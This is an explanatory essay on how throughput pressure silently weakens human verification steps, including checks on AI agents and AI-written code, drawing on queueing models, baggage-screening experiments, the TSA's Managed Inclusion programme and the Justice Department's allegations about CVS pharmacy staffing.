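# Throughput pressure and the silent weakening of AI oversight

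## Verification steps and what happens when demand exceeds their capacity

Human oversight of artificial intelligence consists largely of verification steps, which are points where a person must examine something an AI system has produced or proposes to do, and can stop it from going further. Lawmakers rely heavily on such steps. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for instance, requires that people oversee high-risk systems and be able to detect and address anomalies. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that such rules presuppose reviewers with the capacity to scrutinise what they approve, regardless of volume.

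Much AI oversight depends on four kinds of verification step. The first is approval of agent actions. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks such as sending email or editing files, and its operator can require a person's consent before certain actions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes software that pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. The second is review of AI-written code, in which a programmer checks a proposed change before it enters the shared codebase. This task is growing as AI tools write more code. The third is human confirmation of AI-assisted decisions, in which a caseworker or doctor receives a recommendation from an AI system and signs off the outcome. The fourth is testing before release, in which a developer's staff examine a new model for dangerous abilities and bad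 behaviour. The developer publishes the results in a system card, which reports the model's abilities, its safety tests and the reasons for release. Testing a whole model takes far longer than the other three checks, but testers can also run short of time.

A reviewer can miss an item that should have been stopped, or raise a false alarm by stopping one that should have passed. Someone whose harmless request is blocked will probably complain the same day, whereas a miss goes unnoticed at first and may surface months later, if ever, as a bug or a lawsuit that somebody else has to trace. A reviewer who has fallen behind therefore has a good reason to err towards passing items.

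A verification step's capacity is the number of items per hour that it can examine to its stated standard. The definition includes the standard because a reviewer can approve items much faster without reading them. Throughput pressure is pressure to pass more items per hour than the step can properly examine, and it can come from a queue, a management target or a competitor's release date.

### Queue, refusal or a thinner check

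When items arrive faster than reviewers can check them and more reviewers can't be added quickly, the queue grows, the organisation turns items away, or each check becomes less thorough. Yom-Tov and Chan (2021) modelled the same options in *Balancing admission control, speedup, and waiting in service systems*, using a service such as a hospital, where managers can let patients wait, send them elsewhere or treat each one faster. In some instances, the best policy was to speed up or divert patients once the number in the system passed a set level.

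Hiring more reviewers helps only temporarily if their workload keeps compounding. Naito calculates that when review work grows by 30 percent a year, doubling capacity delays the overload by 2.6 years.

A growing queue is hard to hide because managers can count the backlog and the people waiting complain. Refusal is even more visible, because the people turned away know about it. For example, when the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month in 2026, every prospective author could read the rule.

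A hurried check leaves the same log entry as a careful one, because the reviewer still opens the item and clicks "approve". Waiting times even improve. The errors the reviewer misses don't appear in any record, since an organisation can count only the errors that somebody finds. In Naito's notation, if *V* items arrive in a period, each contains an error with probability *p*, and reviewers detect an error with probability *d*, then *Vp*(1 − *d*) errors go undetected, while the institution observes, and can learn from, only *Vpd*. A log that holds only a name, a decision and a date won't show that checks have become less careful, but one that also records review time (the time a reviewer spends on one item before deciding) could, provided somebody looks at it.

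For AI agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load per reviewer in advance. When demand exceeds that limit, it recommends slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers, and does not list less thorough checks as an option.

### The arithmetic of a single reviewer

In the simplest queue model, if a reviewer can handle μ items an hour and a smaller number, λ, arrive each hour, an item spends an average of 1/(μ − λ) hours waiting and being reviewed. A reviewer who needs 2 minutes per item can handle 30 an hour.

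| Arrivals per hour | Review time per case | Share of capacity in use | Average time from arrival to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 120 seconds | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 27 | 120 seconds | 90% | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 120 seconds | 97% | 60 minutes |
| 36 | 120 seconds | 120% | none; the backlog grows by 6 an hour |
| 36 | 100 seconds | 100% | none; the queue never settles |
| 36 | 86 seconds | 86% | 10 minutes |

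Delay rises slowly at first, then steeply. Going from 27 to 29 arrivals an hour triples the total time. At 36 arrivals an hour, the formula no longer applies because the backlog grows by 6 cases every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 48 cases are waiting, and the last of them will not be finished for more than an hour and a half.

Cutting each check to 100 seconds raises capacity to 36 an hour and stops that steady growth. But it leaves no slack, so with random arrivals the reviewer never reliably clears a backlog. To restore the 10-minute total, capacity has to exceed arrivals by 6 an hour again, which means 42 cases an hour, or about 86 seconds each. The reviewer could instead keep the full 2 minutes and the 10-minute total if the organisation turned away 12 of every 36 cases. Somebody would have to announce and defend refusing every third applicant, but the reviewer can take 34 seconds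 off each check without anyone having to do so, because nobody times the checks.

The model has one reviewer, who takes cases in order of arrival and never pauses while any are waiting. The queue can grow without limit, and no case leaves it unreviewed. Cases arrive at random, independently of one another, at a constant average rate. Review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The results are long-run averages. Some of these assumptions affect the numbers considerably. If every review took exactly 2 minutes, the total time at 24 arrivals an hour would be 6 minutes instead of 10. Arrivals in bursts would lengthen the waits. With either change, the total time would still rise steeply near full capacity.

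The formula has no term for errors. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, add one in their model of people reviewing AI output. They assume that the chance of an error surviving review falls exponentially with review time, so reviewers catch the easy errors first and each further moment adds less. In an invented example based on that assumption, 2 percent of cases are bad, a 2-minute check misses a tenth of the bad cases, and enough time would catch them all. At 24 arrivals an hour and 2 minutes per case, 48 bad cases come in over 100 hours, and the reviewer catches about 43 and misses about 5. At 36 arrivals an hour and 86 seconds per case, the miss rate rises to about 19 percent, so of the 72 bad cases that come in over 100 hours, the reviewer catches about 58 and misses about 14.

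Misses have nearly tripled, but the organisation counts only catches, which have risen by a third. Turnaround has held steady at 10 minutes, so the reviewer appears to be performing very well.

### Whether people speed up under load

The queue model also assumes that the reviewer's pace does not depend on the length of the queue, but field data contradict this. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, tested the assumption with records from a large US teaching hospital. They studied two very different jobs so that something peculiar to one job could not explain the result.

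The simpler job was patient transport within the hospital, which took about 13 minutes on average. Kc and Terwiesch compared the times of 17,000 journeys with load, the share of transporters busy in that hour, allowing for route, equipment, time of day and the individual transporter. A 20 percent rise in load was associated with journeys about 3 percent, or roughly half a minute, shorter. The other job was the care of 2,740 cardiothoracic surgery patients between 2003 and 2006, who stayed 13 days on average. Here load meant the share of beds in use. A 10 percent rise in load was associated with stays about 20 percent shorter, though occupancy varied so little that few patients' stays changed by more than a day.

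The acceleration did not last. Kc and Terwiesch found that overwork lengthened service times in both jobs. They defined overwork as load above the usual level over the previous four hours for a transporter or the previous week for the surgical unit. In surgery, a rise of 0.1 in the overwork measure was associated with an increase of about 2.2 percentage points in hospital mortality, against an average of 6.8 percent. Load by itself had no significant effect on mortality. But it led to earlier discharges, which were associated with fewer than one extra death per thousand patients in the following 30 days.

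The evidence that people speed up is good, at least for this one hospital, but the evidence on any resulting harm is much patchier. Kc and Terwiesch could not estimate the harm for transport at all, because the hospital timed every journey but kept no data on patients taken to the wrong place or on lapses in handling equipment. Neither job is an inspection, and Kc and Terwiesch left the effect of load on inspection quality, in airport baggage screening for example, to future research.

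Patent examination is closer to AI oversight, since an examiner's whole job is verification. Naito cites evidence that when a promotion cuts the hours examiners have for each application, they search less and grant more, and the average validity of the granted patents falls. The errors tend to be wrongful grants, as expected from the difference in feedback.

Load doesn't always speed people up, and faster work isn't always worse. *Load Effect on Service Times* (Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the field studies and concluded that the effect of load on service time is "It depends." The paper separates the amount of work a case receives, the speed of that work, and the time when nobody is working on the case. A change in any of the three can shorten service time. One of the studies reviewed found that emergency departments did less work per patient when the waiting room was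 crowded, ordering fewer diagnostic tests for less urgent patients. But toll collectors at the George Washington Bridge sped up by chatting less with drivers, and toll collection did not suffer. In an intensive care study, stays were shorter only because patients spent less time waiting for a transfer, and the amount of care was unchanged. Another study found no link between a physician's caseload and the number of relevant questions asked or examinations performed.

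There is also a limit to how much staff can speed up. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* (Berry Jaeker and Tucker, 2017) examines two years of data from 203 California hospitals. Above a certain occupancy, hospitals discharged patients early to relieve congestion, but beyond 93 percent occupancy stays grew longer again, apparently because the patients who remained needed more care. An organisation that relies on its staff to work faster whenever demand peaks will at some point have both less thorough work and a backlog.

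The pace of busy periods can become the normal pace. Delasay and colleagues report that back-office staff at a bank spent less time per order under high load, which the original researchers attributed to skipped tasks such as documentation. *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* (Oliva and Sterman, 2001) suggests that the nature of service work, combined with management practices, pushes providers to deliver less, often in a vicious cycle of eroding standards. In a verification step, this means drift, in which the lower standard used in busy periods gradually replaces the written one.

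Review can weaken under pressure even when reviewers are careful. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer skims each AI draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it properly only if that chance exceeds θ/(κ*K*). Here θ is the loss from delaying everything else in the queue, κ measures how quickly review finds errors, and *K* is the loss from an error that escapes. Congestion raises θ and therefore the threshold, so more drafts go through without a proper check. Drafts above the threshold also get less time. In one worked example, riskier drafts create more rework and congestion, which raises the threshold from about 11 percent to 33 percent. The reviewer then passes drafts with nearly a one-in-three chance of being wrong without checking them properly, just when more of the drafts are risky. The parameters are illustrative, so the direction of the effect is more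 reliable than its size.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, worries about the same result in government offices, where time pressure and productivity targets can turn human confirmation into "procedural theater". The paper is an opinion piece, though it draws partly on his experiments on how people come to rely on AI advice.

### Silent weakening, declared relaxation and useless checks

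Silent weakening occurs when a check loses substance and the organisation's records and public statements do not show the loss. A check can become faster without weakening, as when reviewers merely stop chatting, like the toll collectors.

A declared relaxation is a lighter check that someone authorises in advance, limits in time, records and reports. It can weaken oversight as much as an undeclared one, since an 86-second review misses the same things whether or not a manager has approved it. But when the relaxation is declared, the people responsible for the risk know they are taking it and can later go back to the items that passed. Declared and undeclared relaxations can occur in the same organisation. Simon Bastow recounts on a London School of Economics blog that ministers had approved in principle brief suspensions of one check at the UK border, while managers let suspensions of another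 continue after the Home Secretary had forbidden them.

If a check that has never caught anything really adds nothing, dropping it frees time for more useful checks. *Agent-Native Applications* favours letting agents do routine work without approval as long as they stay within declared limits. But a year without a catch doesn't prove that a check adds nothing, because the log looks the same whether no bad items arrived or the reviewer stopped reading. An organisation can distinguish these cases with seeded test items, which are known problems placed in the normal flow of work to measure whether reviewers catch them. If reviewers reliably catch the seeded items and still find nothing in the real ones, the organisation has a decent argument for abolishing the check and can make it openly. If reviewers miss the seeded items too, the reviewing is at fault, and the empty log is no reason to abolish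 the check.

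## How less time per item leads to missed threats in airport screening

Kc and Terwiesch suggested studying airport baggage screening next, and psychologists have studied it closely. A screener looks at the X-ray image of a bag for several seconds, then either clears the bag or sends it to a colleague for a second search. Researchers can count the misses by planting images of weapons.

### Why hurried searchers stop too soon

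Faster searches produce more errors. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. But time pressure doesn't shorten all searches equally. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) explains why with the self-terminating model of search, in which a person examines objects one at a time and stops on finding a target.

Suppose a screener checks the 12 objects in a bag in random order, spends half a second on each, and recognizes any weapon they check. A harmless bag takes 6 seconds. A bag with one weapon takes 3.25 seconds on average, because the screener stops after finding it. Now suppose the screener has to clear any bag that still looks harmless after 4 seconds. Harmless bags take 2 seconds less, while bags with a weapon take only about 0.4 seconds less on average. The screener misses a third of the weapons, because they would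 have been among the last four objects checked.

Screeners can therefore save time mainly by shortening the searches that find nothing. But if a weapon is among the objects a screener hasn't yet examined, the bag looks just like a harmless one when the screener stops.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A screener may miss more weapons because the weapons have become harder to tell from harmless items such as umbrellas, or because the screener has become more reluctant to call anything a weapon. Signal detection theory, a standard framework for decisions under uncertainty, separates these two causes.

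In this theory, every image gives the viewer some amount of evidence for a threat. Threat images give more on average, but the two ranges overlap, so a cluttered harmless bag can look more suspicious than a well-hidden knife. The viewer answers "threat" whenever the evidence passes a threshold, the criterion. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, and it doesn't depend on where the viewer sets the threshold. If *H* is the hit rate (the share of threat images that the viewer stops) and *F* is the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless images that the viewer stops), the usual formulas for sensitivity, *d′*, and criterion, *c*, are:

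*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. A viewer who stops 84% of threats and 16% of harmless bags has a *d′* of 2 and a *c* of 0, meaning no bias toward stopping or clearing bags. If the same viewer becomes more reluctant to stop bags and *c* rises to 0.5, hits fall to 69% and false alarms to 7%, although sensitivity hasn't changed.

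These formulas assume that the evidence varies as much among threat images as among harmless ones. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, argues that baggage screening breaks this assumption, because threat images vary more. She recommends a corrected measure of sensitivity:

*d*ₐ = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(*H*) − *s* × *z*(*F*)]

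Here *s* is the spread of the evidence among harmless images divided by its spread among threat images. When the two spreads are equal, *d*ₐ equals *d′*. Buser estimated *s* at 0.65 from a laboratory test of 71 professional screeners.

### Five seconds or ten

Rieger and colleagues recruited 48 novices and gave half of them up to 10 seconds per X-ray image and the other half up to 5. Each person judged 240 images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Participants saw the whole bag for a fifth of a second before the image turned grey. They then had to move a small window across it with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each bag they inspected. In half of the trials, an automated aid that was right 85% of the time indicated beforehand whether the bag held a threat.

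The analysis covers 45 of the 48 people. The other three, all from the 5-second group, stopped answering or searching in the second half of the experiment, so the results may slightly understate the harm from the shorter limit.

Overall accuracy was 90.4% for people who had 10 seconds and 83.7% for people who had 5. Sensitivity, measured as *d*ₐ, was 2.81 with 10 seconds and 1.96 with 5. The criterion shifted towards "no threat", from −0.244 to −0.048, which means the 5-second group had little of the 10-second group's bias towards stopping a bag. Misses rose from about 6 to about 16 per 100 threat images. The higher figure gives extra weight to threats in unusual positions, and it is about 15 if every threat image counts equally.

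The reported averages imply that false alarms also rose, from about 14 to about 18 per 100 harmless images. Greater reluctance to report a threat can't explain that rise, because it would reduce false alarms. The simple formulas for *d′* and *c* give a rough estimate of the effect each change would have had by itself.

| Condition | Misses per 100 threat images | False alarms per 100 harmless images |
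|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, as measured | 6 | 14 |
| 5 seconds, if only the criterion had moved | 8 | 10 |
| 5 seconds, if only sensitivity had fallen | 11 | 23 |
| 5 seconds, as measured | 15 | 18 |

Lower sensitivity alone would have added more false alarms than misses. The shift in criterion removed about half of those extra false alarms but also caused more missed weapons. Part of the shift may come from the experiment's rules, which counted an image as a "no threat" answer if time ran out. Time presumably ran out more often at 5 seconds. Any workplace that lets unanswered items through by default has the same bias.

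The search times fit the self-terminating model well. Correct answers on harmless images took about 6.5 seconds in the 10-second group and 4 seconds in the hurried group. The difference was much smaller on threat images, at about 3.1 and 2.4 seconds. Hurried participants moved the window faster but uncovered less of the harmless bags before they stopped searching.

Participants with less time also relied more on habit. Rieger and colleagues placed 70% of the threats in the same quarter of the image. With 10 seconds per image, participants found threats equally well in that quarter and elsewhere. With 5 seconds, their accuracy was 4.8 percentage points lower when the threat was outside that quarter. This matters for any check against deliberate attackers, because they can choose an unusual place.

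### When almost every bag is harmless

Half of the images in this experiment held a threat. In real airport baggage, the share is well below 1%, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When threats are rare, that alone makes people miss a larger share of them. In the experiment that started this line of research, Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training doesn't remove the problem, which also affects radiologists and US airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

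The usual explanation for missing rare targets is a shift in criterion. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how people raise fewer false alarms, score fewer hits and decide "no threat" sooner when targets are rare. Buser found lower hit and false-alarm rates among her 71 professionals when one image in eight held a threat instead of one in two. She had told them the proportion in advance, but the effect took time to develop, so they seem to have learned it from seeing so many harmless bags. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes instead that searchers who rarely find anything stop paying attention.

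Giving screeners more time per item may not help much. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including forcing people to answer more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that detection improved only when people were given short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer. That remedy also raised false alarms.

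People are more likely to answer "no threat" when threats are rare, and also when they are rushed. Rieger and colleagues did not vary how rare threats were, so their experiment can't show how the two effects combine, and their miss rates can't be used to estimate those at a real checkpoint.

### Whether hurried people lean on an automated aid

In earlier experiments that Rieger and colleagues discuss, Rice and colleagues found that people under extreme time pressure followed an automated aid's advice more closely. With a highly reliable aid, this could offset the harm from the time pressure or even improve performance.

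Rieger and colleagues found no such effect. Their participants were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%), and time pressure did not significantly change how much they relied on it. The earlier experiments used much tighter time limits, which may have left people little choice but to follow the advice. The aid in the newer experiment was also wrong in 15% of cases, on a task that most people could do well unaided. With only 45 participants, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest increase in reliance.

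The 5-second group would have done better if they had followed the aid, whose own sensitivity was 2.59 against their 1.96 and which missed only 1 threat in 30. Rieger and colleagues consider it sensible that participants did not depend on the aid more, but that was true only of the 10-second group.

With the aid, people stopped searching harmless bags sooner and uncovered less of the image. If the human check is meant to catch the aid's mistakes, this weakens it even where overall accuracy holds up, because the person is no longer looking independently.

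### Evidence from working screeners

Professional screeners don't usually work against a countdown, and load affects them far less than the 5-second limit affected the novices.

Buser and colleagues followed screeners at a European airport for four months. EU rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes, but one group of 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time in a room away from the checkpoint. The researchers measured hit rates with seeded threats, which are fictional weapons that software projects onto images of real bags. The group's sessions covered about 250,000 images and more than 6,000 seeded threats. The hit rate stayed stable during a session at low or average load, and declined only when a screener was handling many images per minute.

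As sessions went on, the screeners also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a second search. Buser interprets this as saving effort, with screeners becoming less willing to stop a bag but no worse at recognising threats. That is plausible, but the study measured "load" as the number of images a screener examined per minute, so a naturally fast worker counted as heavily loaded even when nobody was waiting. Load, time on task and the other measured conditions together explained only 1.8% of the variation in hits, while differences between screeners and between their sessions explained 13.2%.

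A much larger study found a similar effect. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analysed two years of decisions by 1,482 screeners on 642,035 images with seeded threats. Screeners detected a smaller share of the threats as load and time on task increased, and the decline over a session was steeper under high load. But its model implies that a load one standard deviation above average lowered the detection rate by only about 0.2 percentage points, from roughly 87%. By comparison, a screener one standard deviation below average in skill caught about 80% of the threats, and one who was one standard deviation above average caught about 92%.

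The small effect of load may partly reflect how the researchers measured it. They had only each screener's daily average, so a very busy half-hour could be averaged out by quiet ones. In addition, the novices had half the time on every image and could not ask for a second search.

Latscha and colleagues also compared screening beside the queue with screening in a quiet remote room. The same screeners caught 1.14 percentage points more threats in the remote room, or about 9% fewer misses. They recognised threats faster there and spent longer on the bags they wrongly cleared. Latscha and colleagues suggest that screeners in the remote room were readier to stop a bag because they didn't see the delay that a false alarm causes. The study couldn't confirm this, since the airport's system did not record false alarms and the two places also differed in noise and perhaps lighting.

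It is less clear whether long queues make screeners hurry. In *Operating Characteristics of Passenger Screening Processes*, Leone and Das studied inspection times at 18 US checkpoints and found no sign that they depended on passenger volume. Screeners at small airports, which had the fewest passengers, were the fastest, at 5.8 seconds per item against 7 at large ones. However, most of the data came from peak hours, so the comparison had no quiet periods. Leone and Das also could not measure detection. They knew which items screeners had cleared or stopped, but not whether the stopped items held anything prohibited, because of restrictions imposed by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency responsible for US airport screening.

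An earlier observational study by Marin and colleagues, summarised by Leone and Das, did find that screeners sped up when queues were long, but only for passengers with laptops. For these passengers, screeners became less likely to detect a threat and less likely to clear a harmless item correctly, which means their sensitivity fell, as in the experiment with novices.

Leone and Das also calculated the effect of a time limit that sends every item with an unfinished inspection to a second search, the opposite of the default that Rieger and colleagues used. At large airports, a 10-second limit would send about 17% of items to the second search, and a 5-second limit would send 48%. Such a rule stops a hurried screener from passing unexamined items, but a search by hand took more than three minutes, so an airport would need many more people at the search tables.

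### Managed Inclusion

Sometimes the organisation itself shortens the check. In 2011 the TSA introduced PreCheck, a lighter form of screening for travellers it considered low-risk, who could keep their shoes on and leave laptops in their bags. At times too few of these travellers arrived to keep the special lanes busy, so in November 2012 the agency added a programme called Managed Inclusion. An officer used a tablet that randomly picked other passengers for the faster lanes.

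GAO's *Aviation Security* (2014), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes the programme as a way to use the lanes more efficiently. It was also meant to help the TSA reach its internal target of giving 25% of passengers expedited screening by the end of 2013. The TSA expected its risk-based programmes to save $100 million in the 2015 budget year, mostly by employing fewer screeners.

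The TSA still applied several layers of security to these passengers. It kept people on its high-risk lists out of the lanes, and officers watched the queue for suspicious behaviour. Dogs sniffed for explosives, or staff swabbed some passengers' hands for traces. The agency had tested each layer separately and concluded that together they gave more security than its baseline. But it had never tested them together, although its own security office had recommended doing so in January 2013. When the GAO auditors asked in 2014 how the agency would test them together, it could not give them a plan.

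The auditors also had doubts about the individual layers. In an earlier review, GAO had found no proof that officers could reliably identify dangerous passengers by their behaviour. Records from early 2014 showed that airports did not always meet the requirements for hand swabs. Yet the TSA had certified to Congress that one in four passengers was eligible for expedited screening without any lowering of security standards.

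Roth (2015), then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, criticised the TSA for admitting random passengers to the expedited lanes without assessing their risk. In November 2015 the TSA dropped the version of Managed Inclusion that used hand swabs and kept the programme only at airports with dogs. It also tightened the scoring it used to identify low-risk travellers. According to *Aviation Security*, GAO's testimony to the Senate (Grover, 2016), these changes reduced the number of people receiving expedited screening by 20%.

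The agency finally studied the dog-based system as a whole in the summer of 2016, more than three and a half years after the programme began. GAO later confirmed that the study's design met accepted standards. The TSA's ordinary tests of its screeners had also turned out to be unreliable. Grover reports that when a contractor repeated the agency's covert tests at 40 airports, screeners at most of them did worse than when local TSA staff had run the tests.

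The TSA ran Managed Inclusion openly, so passengers and Congress knew that some people were getting a lighter check. None of these audits showed that an attacker had exploited it, and the extra explosives checks may have compensated for those the faster lanes skipped. But the agency said the overall system was secure before it had the evidence, while it was expanding the faster lanes and planning to cut staff. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that investigators raised a similar concern in a classified audit about a 2025 decision to let passengers keep their shoes on. They were concerned that scanners could not yet reliably detect threats hidden in footwear when the change was made.

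## How speed targets and thin staffing weaken pharmacy checks

A pharmacist checks each prescription drug before it reaches the patient and can refuse to hand it over. In a pharmacy chain, the employer can limit the time for this check through staffing levels, bonuses and an on-screen timer, much as researchers set the time limit in the baggage experiment.

*Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* describes how hospital pharmacists check a drug's dose, route, frequency and duration against the patient's age, sex, weight, kidney function, allergies and other medicines. Once the drug is ready, a pharmacist also checks the label and contents against the prescription. Software displays alerts, such as for dangerous drug interactions, and the pharmacist decides whether each one matters for the patient.

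For opioids and other controlled drugs, pharmacists must also judge whether the prescription has a legitimate medical purpose, because US law forbids them to fill it otherwise. They have to look for warning signs, such as early refills or cash payments by someone with insurance. The Justice Department's *Consolidated Complaint in Intervention* (2024), from a lawsuit against CVS, the largest US pharmacy chain, lists the steps in the company's policies for resolving doubts about a prescription. These included reviewing the patient's history, calling the prescriber, and checking a state database of what the patient has obtained from other pharmacies. CVS told its pharmacists to record how they had resolved each doubt and to refuse the prescription if any remained.

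A pharmacist who approves a prescription vouches for all of this, including any database search or phone call that they skipped.

### Reported errors at a Houston hospital

Gorbach and colleagues (2015), in *Frequency of and risk factors for medication errors by pharmacists during order verification*, studied a large medical centre in Houston, Texas. Over a year, 50 pharmacists verified 1,887,751 medication orders, and staff reported 92 errors, or 4.87 per 100,000 orders. Severity rates in Pharmacy Times imply that about 19 were near misses, 71 reached a patient without causing harm, and 2 caused harm.

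Busier shifts had more errors. There were 2.58 errors per 100 shifts when pharmacists verified 100 to 200 orders per shift, 8.44 at 201 to 400 orders, and 11.11 above 400.

These figures seem to contradict the overall rate of 4.87 errors per 100,000 orders. At that rate, a pharmacist who verified 200 orders every shift would make about one reported error in 100 shifts. Yet the quietest group's rate is 2.58 per 100 shifts, and the other two groups are also far above what the overall rate would allow. The three groups can't all be worse than their combined average.

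This is probably because the two halves of the comparison count different things. *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, a thesis on the same data, defines workload as the average number of orders verified per pharmacist per shift, but the errors seem to be those of everyone on duty. If the pharmacy ran three shifts a day from July 2011 to June 2012, it had 1,098 shifts, and 92 errors come to 8.4 per 100 shifts, which falls among the three published rates. Each shift would have handled about 1,700 orders, shared among several pharmacists.

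On that reading, total errors per shift clearly rise with workload, but the risk per order is harder to establish. Suppose every shift had the same number of pharmacists, and the three groups averaged 150, 300 and 450 orders per pharmacist.

| Orders per pharmacist per shift | Reported errors per 100 shifts | Errors, relative to the quietest group | Errors per order, relative to the quietest group |
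|---|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | 2.58 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 201–400 | 8.44 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Over 400 | 11.11 | 4.3 | 1.4 |

Under these assumptions, an order on a busy shift would be about one and a half times as likely to contain a reported error as an order on a quiet one. But if the shifts in the middle group had about 64 percent more pharmacists than those in the quietest group, they would also have handled about 64 percent more orders, and their extra risk per order would disappear. Staffing did vary, and the error rate differed with the number of pharmacists on duty and was higher on weekdays than at weekends. The published rates therefore don't show whether pharmacists checked each order less well or made more errors only because they handled more orders.

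The error count has its own weakness because it came from a voluntary reporting system. Staff on a hectic shift have less time to notice and report errors, so the true increase may be steeper than the reported one. On the other hand, a shift with more staff has more people who might notice a mistake.

Kevin Garey, one of the researchers, told Pharmacy Times that the process was "remarkably safe overall", and by the reported figures it was. But Gianutsos (2025), in a training course for pharmacists, cites a review of 62 studies that found dispensing errors in 1.6 percent of cases, more than 300 times the Houston rate. Unreported mistakes probably explain some of the gap, but perhaps not all of it, because those studies covered other kinds of pharmacy and defined errors in different ways. Gianutsos also reports pharmacists' accounts of colleagues hiding small mistakes, and most state pharmacy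 boards don't require pharmacies to report errors.

### Dangerous combinations in community pharmacies

Malone and colleagues (2007) studied dispensing risk without relying on anyone to report a mistake. They combined a survey of community pharmacies with insurance claims, which show when a pharmacy has dispensed two drugs that may be harmful together. The risk of dispensing such a combination rose by about 3 percent for each extra prescription dispensed per pharmacist hour. If that effect compounds, ten more per pharmacist hour would raise the risk by about a third.

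Pharmacies with more automation dispensed more of these combinations. Machines that count tablets and print labels may bring prescriptions to the pharmacist faster without speeding up the judgement about interactions. Pharmacists may also rely too much on the software, or pharmacies with automation may differ in some other way. The study's data don't show which of these explanations apply.

Not every combination in the claims was an error, since a doctor may deliberately prescribe two interacting drugs and monitor the patient. The study also didn't examine whether patients came to harm, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Pharmacist workload and pharmacy characteristics* (2010), a summary from the US government's health research agency.

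Older studies that Gianutsos cites found that errors increased significantly once volume passed 20 to 24 prescriptions an hour. At 24 an hour, a pharmacist has two and a half minutes for each, with no time left for phone calls or vaccinations. In a national survey released in 2022, nearly three-quarters of pharmacists said they didn't have enough time to do their clinical work safely.

In 2016, the Chicago Tribune came closer to testing the check directly. Its reporters presented pharmacies with pairs of prescriptions that were dangerous together, much as an organisation would use seeded test items. According to Gianutsos, 52 percent of the pharmacies failed to warn the customer. The figure for CVS was 63 percent, the worst of any chain, according to the Justice Department's complaint. The test did not measure how much of the failure was due to haste.

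### How CVS allegedly built speed into the job

The Justice Department's lawsuit against CVS describes in detail how an employer's targets might produce such failures. It accused the company of knowingly filling invalid prescriptions for controlled drugs from October 2013 onwards. CVS strongly disputed the allegations and settled in 2026 without admitting wrongdoing, so they were never tested at trial.

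According to the complaint, CVS set each pharmacy's staffing by estimating how long every task should take and applying those times to the number of prescriptions it expected. It based the estimates on timings of selected pharmacists who were doing well on its performance measures. It allegedly never asked whether they were also doing the checks the law required.

Suppose a full check takes four minutes, but the pharmacists sampled to set the staffing formula skip the state database and finish in two and a half. A pharmacy with 150 prescriptions a day then gets 6.25 hours of a pharmacist's time for checking instead of 10. A pharmacist there who does consult the database will fall behind and look slow. The shortcut has become part of the formula, and the company can truthfully say it has given every pharmacy the hours the formula calls for.

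The complaint also alleges that when executives' spending targets didn't cover the staff hours in the formula, CVS raised the number of prescriptions it expected staff to fill per hour until the targets covered them. A pharmacy that missed the expected rate could then lose staff hours, which made the rate harder to reach the next time.

CVS based each pharmacist's bonus partly on how many prescriptions they filled compared with the company's forecast. It excluded controlled drugs from this count after 2012, but pharmacists still had an incentive to rush them, because time spent on an opioid prescription left less time for the prescriptions that counted. If a customer asked for a drug within 15 minutes, the prescription turned yellow on the screen as the deadline approached and red once it had passed. Managers judged staff partly on how well they kept prescriptions from turning red.

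Customer surveys added to the pressure by asking people whether they were satisfied with the wait. Refusing a prescription often led to a complaint. The Justice Department alleges that CVS had no comparable reward for pharmacists who carefully examined a suspicious prescription and recorded the result.

According to the complaint, several supervisors acknowledged that pharmacists weren't checking the state database, and one admitted to having "turned a blind eye". A pharmacist told the company's ethics line that they often ignored computer alerts for dangerous drug combinations because they had so many prescriptions to verify. The ethics line received hundreds of complaints about understaffing. For every complaint quoted in the lawsuit, management allegedly concluded that the pharmacy's staffing hours were in line with those of other CVS pharmacies and that it needed no more. Comparing pharmacies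 with one another couldn't reveal a shortage that affected all of them.

### Controls that CVS tried and dropped

In 2018 CVS tested a checklist for certain high-risk opioids. Pharmacists had to record the dose, the diagnosis, any warning signs, and whether they had checked the state database and contacted the prescriber. Many participants saw its benefits. The Justice Department alleges that CVS cancelled the checklist after estimating that it would add $11 million in labour costs.

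A year later CVS added software that flagged very high opioid doses and a particularly risky combination of drugs. At first the pharmacist had to call the prescriber before filling a flagged prescription. The software produced an overwhelming number of alerts, and CVS allegedly paused it, dropped the required call and restarted it in November 2019. An internal analysis then found that, more than 80 percent of the time, pharmacists chose not to call.

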